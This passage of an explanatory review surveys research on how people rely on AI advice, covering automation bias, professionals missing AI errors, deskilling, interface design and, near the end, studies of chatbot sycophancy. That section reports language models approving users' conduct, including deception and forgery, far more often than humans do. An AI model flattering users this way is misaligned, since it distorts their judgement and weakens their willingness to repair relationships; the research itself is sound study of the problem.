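Even people who reject an AI's advice may be affected by it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment in which participants became less confident when advice presented as an AI's disagreed with them. Confidence fell more among those who rejected the advice than among those who accepted it. This is to be expected, because people who keep their own answer still disagree with the AI, which gives them a reason to doubt themselves. Counting how often people accept or reject advice would not measure this effect.

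Musso and Kappes did not test whether the recommendations were accurate or profitable, so we cannot tell from their results whether people relied on them appropriately. But the average weight of advice reported on their poster was 0.43, slightly below the 0.5 that is generally rational for well-meant, independent advice. If the advice was as good as people's own first judgements, they gave it somewhat too little weight whether it came from a human or an AI, which would suggest a general tendency to favour their own opinions.

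### Overrating one's own information

A fact-checking experiment supports this explanation. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid untrained people online to classify statements as true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true. These probabilities were calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely to be true were true.

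If an AI is calibrated, there is a simple test of whether people give it enough weight. When the AI gives a statement probability *x* of being true, a person who always follows the AI will be right with probability *x* if *x* is above one half, and 1 − *x* if it is below. When the AI was confident, people who saw its probability were significantly less accurate than they would have been by always following it.

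Agarwal and colleagues asked whether people trusted the AI too little or themselves too much. They compared people's judgements with and without the AI's probability to estimate how people combined it with their own information. People responded about as strongly as they should have to the AI's probability, but too strongly to their own evidence.

People can accept an AI's stated confidence and still give it too little influence if they overrate their own evidence. Suppose an AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, which is odds of 9 to 1. A participant has independent evidence that the statement is false, and evidence of this quality is right 80% of the time, or 4 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 9 to 4 that the statement is true, a probability of about 69%. But if the participant treats the evidence as worth 16 to 1, the odds become 9 to 16 and the probability falls to 36%,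 so the participant answers "false" despite accepting the AI's 90%.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. People can make less effort, which may look like automation bias, and still give the AI too little weight, because they gather information before deciding how much it is worth. Without the AI, the participant in the example might have searched for longer and found evidence worth 5 to 1. After seeing the AI's 90%, they stop at 4 to 1, but still treat that evidence as 16 to 1 and overrule the AI.

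Making less effort can be sensible when the AI is probably right, as long as people then follow its advice. These participants checked less but still did not follow the AI enough. Their reduced effort did little harm here because it only slightly lowered the quality of their own information.

Agarwal and colleagues compared participants with a statistical rule that made the best use of both the participants' judgements and the AI's. They attributed at least 7.7% of people's wrong classifications to poor weighing of evidence. The true share is uncertain and could be higher, but many errors may have occurred because people lacked the information they needed.

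The cause also differs between studies. In a 2023 study of medical diagnosis, Agarwal and other colleagues found a similar under-response and attributed it to too little confidence in the AI. Telling people how accurate an AI is might help in that case, but it would do less for the fact-checkers, who already gave the AI's probability about the right weight. They needed to learn how often they themselves were wrong.

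The researchers used their first results to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work, then tested each one. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

| Statements on which the AI is confident | Statements on which the AI is uncertain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides | People decide, seeing the AI's probability | Highest of the five |
| AI decides | People decide without the AI | No clear difference from the row above |
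| People decide, seeing the AI's probability | People decide, seeing the AI's probability | Highest if people must decide every case |
| People decide, seeing one of three signals, such as "likely true" | People decide, seeing one of three signals | No clear difference from the row above |
| People decide without the AI | People decide without the AI | Significantly lower than with the AI's probability |

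In this experiment, the best arrangement of people and AI was significantly more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI. People helped mainly with the statements on which the AI was unsure, and showing them the AI's probability for those statements added almost nothing. Earlier research had suggested hiding some of the AI's information so that people would keep making an effort, but Agarwal and colleagues found that full disclosure was best for any statement left to people, because the benefit of more precise information outweighed the loss of effort.

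They also estimated the results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best arrangement would still leave a substantial, though much smaller, share of statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a probability from the newer model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

These results seem to conflict with those of Shaw and Nave, whose participants followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers when they consulted it. The form of the advice may explain much of the difference. Their chatbot gave arguments for answers that were already tempting, whereas GPT-4o gave the fact-checkers only a probability to weigh against what they knew. Jones and colleagues likewise found that a conversation persuaded people more often than a bare answer.

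### Who makes which error

Differences between groups are harder to establish than average tendencies because researchers cannot randomly assign people a profession or an upbringing. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant identified a target in an imagined military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

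The cadets showed better calibrated trust in the algorithm than the public and were less prone to bias. One reason to expect this was that they take classes on military technology and AI, and expect to use such systems when lives are at stake. But there were also reasons to expect the opposite, as officers might over-rely on AI because they have to decide quickly or because they know their own limits in fast-moving combat.

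Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The researchers had also surveyed the public earlier, when people had less experience of AI. Only 45% of the cadets contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested or careful. The national security professionals Logg studied gave algorithms too little weight, so working in security does not in itself produce good calibration.

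People's attitudes toward AI may also matter. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes research in which people tried to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. Those with more positive views of AI did worse, but only when their guidance came from an AI rather than a human. This fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. In the investment experiments, however, distrust did not make people less responsive to AI.

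The same person can also make both errors, depending on what the advice says. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe one such pattern, "selective adherence", in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with between 605 and 1,345 participants, and found no general tendency to follow an algorithm against other evidence. But members of the public followed advice more when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether from an algorithm or a human expert.

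The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results when policing childcare benefits. The experiment therefore does not show that officials would avoid the pattern without such a scandal.

Average measures of reliance can hide selective adherence. Someone who gives a weight of 0.8 to advice that confirms a prejudice and 0.2 to advice that contradicts it has an average weight of 0.5, which looks ideal.

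### Conditions that favour each error

How much weight people give AI advice seems to depend most on whether they already have an opinion. Fact-checkers who had their own evidence overrated it, and Logg's participants relied less on an algorithm when the alternative was their own estimate. People without an answer have nothing to defend, and this was true of many participants who were asked Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions. Asking people to answer before they see advice may therefore make them more likely to keep their answer, whether it is right or wrong.

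People are more likely to abandon an AI adviser after seeing it make mistakes in an uncertain task, even if it is still better at the task than they are. They are also more likely to stop checking its answers after a long run of correct ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied.

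How much each kind of error matters also depends on how often the AI is right. The two imagined users described earlier, one who accepted nearly everything and one who was more sceptical, did equally well with an AI that was right in 80 of 100 cases. If the AI were right in 95 cases and the users kept the same habits, the first would get about 92 right and the second about 82, both fewer than the AI alone. The second user would still be much better at catching the AI's mistakes, but would lose nearly 17 right answers by rejecting good advice and only one by accepting bad advice.

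## How well professionals catch AI errors

Many organisations have a qualified person review AI output for errors, which works only if that person notices them. Professionals such as doctors and lawyers follow a good deal of wrong advice, even though they know the subject, may have had training in how AI fails, and have to answer for the result. The students in Skitka's study, by contrast, had an unfamiliar task and nothing at stake.

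### Training in how AI fails

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with errors deliberately added in three of the six cases.

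Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

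These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, they differed by about 28 points on the cases with errors. But both groups had advice, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice, not with working alone. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from lacking correct advice, which would have put even a physician who noticed every planted error at a disadvantage.

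The trial also cannot show whether the course helped. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, that all the physicians had taken it, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The physicians still made errors after the training, though it may have reduced them.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that trained physicians can do better. It gave 72 of them six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other models' assessments. That group scored 7.6 points higher.

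### Experience and time pressure

Experienced professionals resist wrong advice better than novices do, but it still often misleads them. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a good reputation, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

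This experiment also lacks a comparison with unaided work. A smaller experiment, with ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, includes one. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. The additional misses are omission errors, and they are clear evidence that the AI made the readers worse on those cases. However, the test set contained far more AI mistakes than a screening clinic would see, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

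This deference may have little to do with machines. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. But in Klingbeil's trust game, only the advice attributed to an AI swayed the players. The difference may be that doctors routinely take advice from specialist colleagues.

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which found the 7% automation bias rate described earlier, used a working AI that made errors naturally. An estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share needed for direct DNA sequencing. Despite the automation bias, the AI reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

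For half of the images, the pathologists worked against a ten-second countdown. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Shaw and Nave likewise found that time pressure did not make people follow a chatbot's wrong answers more often. The pathologists did move closer to the AI's figure under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means adopting it in full. In the overturned cases, their final estimates were 27.8 points off with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but the difference in error could easily be chance, because there were only 19 cases on each side and the errors varied widely.

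More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. The difference between those with under five years' experience and those with over 15 was about 0.18 on the same scale. The measure includes reliance on good advice as well as bad, so some of the difference may be under-reliance by the more experienced pathologists.

Professionals can also gain much more from AI advice than they lose. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about cases, first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed wrong answers to right ones almost five times as often as the reverse. When the model's advice was wrong, physicians kept 92% of their right answers if it had no supporting citation, but only 35% if it had one. The physicians also judged whether the citations supported the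 advice, and some may have judged more generously when they already found the advice convincing. Still, a citation that looks relevant seems to make physicians less likely to catch errors they would otherwise usually catch.

Harm becomes rare when the AI is very accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Adopting the model's error harmed the pathologist's reading in 12 of those cases, or 0.2% of all readings, compared with 7% in the tumour-cell experiment, where the AI made substantial errors on about half of the images. But that is still one in ten of the model's errors, and the pathologists may have got some of the other 108 cases wrong without the AI's influence.

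### The duty to review

Clinicians can miss a computer's errors even when they are responsible for real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

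Professionals sometimes miss errors that take no difficult judgement to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, describes an appeal in which neither the lawyer who cited certain court cases nor the trial court that relied on them in its order had noticed that the cases did not exist. Peer reviewers for leading conferences have also missed invented references in papers. Anyone can look up whether a case or reference exists, so Jovchevski and colleagues would call these failures to check weak automation bias. These examples do not show how often review fails, because an invented case that a lawyer catches and deletes never reaches a court.

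Staying alert for errors is especially hard when they are rare. The same paper cites a 1.47% rate of invented content in AI-written clinical summaries, or about one case in 68. A doctor who has found nothing wrong in dozens of summaries has little reason to expect an error in the next one.

Legal responsibility can also make reviewers more likely to accept or to reject an AI's advice. Sánchez notes that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a right one. Reviewers worried about blame may find it safer to agree with the AI, as some of the Canadian judges and lawyers who used risk-assessment software did.

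A randomised trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, offers some reassurance. A statistical classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assessments from the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but little evidence about whether doctors occasionally accept a wrong suggestion, since that would hardly change the notes as a whole.

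### How help can leave accuracy unchanged

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks like those involved in overseeing AI for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a study led by Sampura Research. The participants were online workers who do AI-related tasks, so they had some experience of such work but no particular expertise in the subjects.

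The 3,957 questions included whether a chatbot's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three people answered each question alone, three answered it with help from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three with help from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, while Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in those it was confident about. The researchers used the most common answer in each group of three as that group's answer.

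Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's and 64.5% with Gemini's. But on the questions that Sonnet itself got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when people had its help. On those it got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. The effect is easier to see in numbers per 1,000 questions, calculated from these rates:

| | Right without help | Right with Sonnet's help |
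|---|---|---|
| 653 questions that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| 347 questions that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 questions | 625 | 617 |

People gained 48 right answers where Sonnet was right and lost 56 where it was wrong. The loss per question was more than twice the gain, but Sonnet was right almost twice as often as it was wrong, so the total number of right answers barely changed. Similarly, people caught 21.8% of Gemini's errors instead of 36.2%, but a larger gain on the other questions raised the total by two points.

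The problem would be harder to notice with a more accurate AI. If Sonnet had been right on 95% of the questions and its help had changed people's accuracy by the same amounts, their total accuracy would have risen by about six points, even though they caught fewer of its errors.

The total also counts all mistakes equally, although approving a dangerous robot plan is usually worse than refusing a harmless one. People's accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

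Listing alternatives did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's preferred answer to a question about deception was wrong but the list also included the right one, only 11% of professionals who picked a listed answer picked the right one. They saw the answers in random order and did not know which one Sonnet preferred, so they were not simply deferring to its first choice. Sonnet may have given more persuasive reasons for the wrong answer, or the professionals may have been prone to the same mistake as Sonnet.

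These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed. They also scored "Sonnet's errors" from a separate test of the model, whose answers sometimes differed from the advice people saw. On two sets of questions, the tested models could search the web but the assistants could not. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which AI did badly, so the error rate can't be applied to ordinary use.

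### Loss of unaided skill

A reviewer who uses AI every day might also become worse at the work without it, which researchers call deskilling. The most direct evidence comes from a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced doctors performed 795 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and 648 without it in the three months after, while using it for other patients. The share of these colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

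The physician Robert Wachter, quoted in Scientific American, sees the result as a sign that even highly skilled professionals may get worse as they come to depend on AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises several objections from critics. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, the main detection rate fell at all four centres, so a problem at a single centre is unlikely to explain the result, but the size of the fall varied greatly.

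A Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) did not find the same decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after, but this difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

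Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the decline may be temporary. Budzyń's group wrote that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians less motivated and less focused. Lost focus could return faster than lost skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little to lose, since the AI had not improved their detection.

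The Norwegian trial is too small to rule out deskilling. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

Liu, Christian and Dumbalska (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. After having AI help, people did worse without it and gave up more readily. This is good evidence of a short-term effect, but not of professionals losing a skill built up over years. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of 52 novice software engineers in which those with AI understood the code less well. Failing to gain a skill in this way could matter more for future reviewers than losing an old one.

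Forecasts of severe long-term decline have little evidence behind them. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits a rate of skill loss to the decline in each of a few studies, and gets 2% a week from the Polish one. Because the rate was chosen to match the decline, the match doesn't test the model. A loss of 2% a week would compound to about 65% in a year, but the Polish measurements stopped after three months.

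### What a reviewer can add

Human review can make a good AI's output worse, even when the reviewers have lost no skill. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the study by Shi and colleagues, replacing Sonnet's answers with those of the people it helped would have corrected 71 errors per 1,000 questions and introduced 107. A rule that a human must review every output is therefore little evidence of safety unless someone has measured how many errors the reviewers catch and how many they add.

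Defenders of human review can reply that a reviewer often knows, or can find out, something the AI cannot. A doctor can examine the patient, and a lawyer can open the case that a brief cites. Even the online workers, when working alone, gave the right answer on 12.7% of all questions while Sonnet gave a wrong one. Someone who always knew whose answer to use would therefore have reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with Sonnet's 65.3%. The workers' errors also overlapped less with the two models' errors than the models' errors did with each other, so a person could be more useful than a second AI.

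This argument is sound, but it depends on the reviewer using the extra information. On a set of factual questions, people who saw suggestions from Sonnet, which could not search the web, were 26 points less accurate than people who saw none. The instructions apparently did not forbid searching, and people who saw a suggested answer probably searched less, although nobody recorded what they did. The pilots in the early simulator study also had five other indicators of a fire available when they shut down a healthy engine.

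Another option is to send people only the cases they are likely to get right, but those cases are hard to identify. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below using the human group or the AI alone, whichever was better. Rules that rely on the AI's confidence tend to miss mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

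Dividing work between radiologists and AI has succeeded in breast screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, within the margin the researchers had set. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in such tasks because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the failures in open-ended diagnosis.

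Professionals cannot detect some AI faults by reviewing single cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw these alerts one patient at a time, and no single patient's record could have shown them how often the model was wrong.

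## How interfaces that remove effort change what users do

Frictionless design means removing the effort, delays and extra steps between users and what they want. A chatbot designed this way answers before users have thought about the question, and gives one complete reply where a search engine would list several sources. Users can often accept a suggestion with one click, and some products offer suggestions nobody requested. The chatbot is available at any hour, writes much as a person would, and often ends its reply by offering to do more.

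Liu and Almeda (2025), in *Agency Among Agents*, contrast interfaces that remove effort with Wikipedia, where readers choose which links to follow and can see the source of a claim. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, write that follow-up questions and expressions of empathy can make a language model seem more competent and trustworthy than it is.

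These features remove different kinds of effort, so they may have different effects. Round-the-clock availability saves people from waiting for help, but it does not make a wrong answer harder to spot.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a choice rather than an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. People weigh the effort of doing or checking a task against what they would gain by getting it right, though not always consciously. In a simple form, a user checks an answer when

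perceived chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose a user would lose 100 by accepting a wrong answer and 3 by checking any answer, in some unit that combines money, time and effort. The user breaks even on checking when the perceived chance of error is 3%. The user therefore checks if that chance is 5%, because the expected loss from accepting the answer unchecked is 5, but not if it is 2%, when the expected loss is only 2.

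The true chance of error may differ from the perceived one. If polished wording lowers the perceived chance from 5% to 2% while the true chance stays at 5%, the user stops checking and loses an average of 5 per answer, instead of the 3 lost by checking. But if the true chance is 2%, checking every answer would lose 3 to avoid an average loss of 2. Never checking is then a sensible decision, even though the user accepts every wrong answer, which is an over-reliance rate of 100%.

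The formula assumes that a check always finds the error and that correcting it takes no work. If correcting an error takes 20 units of work, finding one saves only 80 units, and the break-even point rises to 3.75%. If correcting an error takes no work but a check finds only half of the errors, the break-even point rises to 6%.

The parts of frictionless design should affect this decision in different ways:

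| Design feature | Likely effect on the decision to check |
|---|---|
| Answer before the user has thought | Lowers the perceived chance of error, because the user has no answer of their own to compare |
| One complete reply | Lowers the perceived chance of error by leaving out disagreement, and raises the cost of checking if the user has to find other sources |
| One-click acceptance | Makes correcting an answer more work than accepting it |
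| Unrequested suggestions | Put an answer in front of people who might have worked it out themselves |
| Constant availability | Changes how often people ask, but not whether they check a given answer |
| Human-like cues | May lower the perceived chance of error |
| Prompts to continue | Raise the cost of checking, because the user has to interrupt the conversation |

The loss from an error depends mainly on what the user does with the answer, and no feature in the table directly changes it. However, an interface that looks the same for film trivia and drug doses doesn't remind users that an error about a dose can do more harm.

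Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Their account predicts this, because checking a suggestion takes more work in a larger maze.

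Some people also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where working out the route alone was hardest, but made no clear difference in the smaller ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and led to more over-reliance than highlighting did. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

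So removing effort reduced over-reliance when it was the effort of checking. A chatbot's explanation seldom makes checking that easy, because the flaw in a false argument isn't visible at a glance. The explanation may even make users think errors are less likely without making errors easier to find. This may be why physicians gave up more of their right answers when wrong advice came with a supporting citation.

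The evidence is mixed on whether people check advice more carefully when they have more to lose from an error. People in the maze experiments accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Shaw and Nave's participants also rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers when they received payment and feedback. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all had experts doing tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review the advice properly. But experts can also check an answer more easily than novices, so the comparison doesn't separate motivation from skill.

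The account also cannot explain why some people look for an error and miss it. A bonus won't help them if they don't know enough to recognise it.

### When correcting an answer takes extra work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, directly tested how the effort of correcting an AI affects what users do. The researchers showed online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure attributed to an AI, such as the company's emissions in a given year, and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves to control the errors.

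Researchers randomly divided the workers into two groups. One group only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect. The other also had to find the right figure in the table and type it in. Rejecting a suggestion therefore took more effort in the second group, while accepting one took the same effort in both.

Workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones, as the cost-benefit account predicts. Ordinary use of a writing or coding assistant is similar, because accepting a suggestion takes one click while replacing it takes work.

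But the extra work did not make the workers less accurate overall. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. After adjusting for the workers' characteristics and the time they spent, accuracy did not differ between the groups. The typing requirement seems mainly to have made people more willing to accept any suggestion, correct or not.

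Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on the last seven tables, where four of the AI's suggestions were wrong and three were right. If the AI had been more reliable, the same readiness to accept its suggestions would have raised accuracy further, though people would still have caught fewer of its errors.

Two other changes had no clear effect on how workers treated the suggestions. The first was making the first three suggestions all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. The second was a £0.75 bonus, offered to half the workers, for accuracy in the top 10%. An average worker's chance of the bonus was worth only 7.5 pence, so this was a weak test of whether higher stakes make people check. Beck and colleagues also suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best.

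Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Workers with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. The researchers had measured these attitudes at least a week before the task, so the task could not have influenced the answers, as it might have in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. But they had attitude scores for only 1,230 workers, and because they could not assign attitudes at random, something else about these people may explain the difference.

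Workers caught 82% of the figures with misspelled or swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors they had to apply the reporting rules to recognise. That gap is far larger than the effect of having to type a correction. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes workers would have made anyway.

### Agreement as the removal of social friction

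People who ask another person for advice risk being told that they behaved badly. A chatbot that takes their side spares them this discomfort and the effort of defending or reconsidering their behaviour. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Under the cost-benefit account, sycophancy lowers the perceived chance of error, because people have little reason to doubt advice that confirms what they already think.

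In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied "social sycophancy", their term for approval of the user's conduct. A chatbot can approve of users' conduct even while contradicting what they wrote, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

Researchers measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They calculated the share of approvals among replies that clearly approved or disapproved. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

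The measurements came from three collections of text. In the collection of general advice questions, the human answers, mostly popular Reddit replies, endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48% higher. They label this gap a difference from the human rate, so they appear to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.

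The second collection contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, chosen because the community had decided they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third collection contained statements about potentially harmful acts, including deception and forgery, and the models endorsed 47% of these.

The forum result can't show a bias towards users without a comparison with posts where the community took the poster's side. The human rate is zero only because the researchers chose posts where the verdict went against the poster, and tossing a coin would have favoured the poster half the time. The advice questions are better evidence because humans and models answered the same questions without any such selection. But the median model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 questions, so the 87% describes a minority of its replies.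 Cheng and colleagues report the same pattern when they used other ways of counting that included the less explicit replies.

The choice of human comparison is also open to dispute. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who argued that popular online comments may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they often flatter too. Cheng and colleagues agree in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that no single human comparison is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, among other things. They chose outsiders with no stake in the conflict because many users expect AI to be neutral, and they found similar results when they used paid online workers instead. It remains unknown whether friends would agree with users as often as the models did.

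The models are also old, so the exact rates may not hold for current chatbots. According to the paper's first version, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues posted in 2025 under the same title, the tests ran from March to August 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how agreement affects users. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where a Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of approval, compared with disapproval, on seven- or eight-point scales.

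| Effect of approval on | Imagined conflict, 804 people | Imagined conflict, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

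Approval from the adviser made people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. It also made them trust the adviser more and want to use it again. The effects on judgement were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about them and had often already made up their minds. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person, 75% of people who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

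In the first experiment, half the replies were warm and informal and half were neutral and machine-like. The tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. In the second experiment, telling people that a human had written the reply raised their opinion of it but did not change how much its approval influenced them. Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

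One reason for the effect may be that approving replies rarely mentioned the other person's point of view. In the live conversations, fewer than 10% of the approving chatbot's messages did, while the disapproving chatbot mentioned it much more often. A user who reads only arguments that they were right has less reason to question their first opinion.

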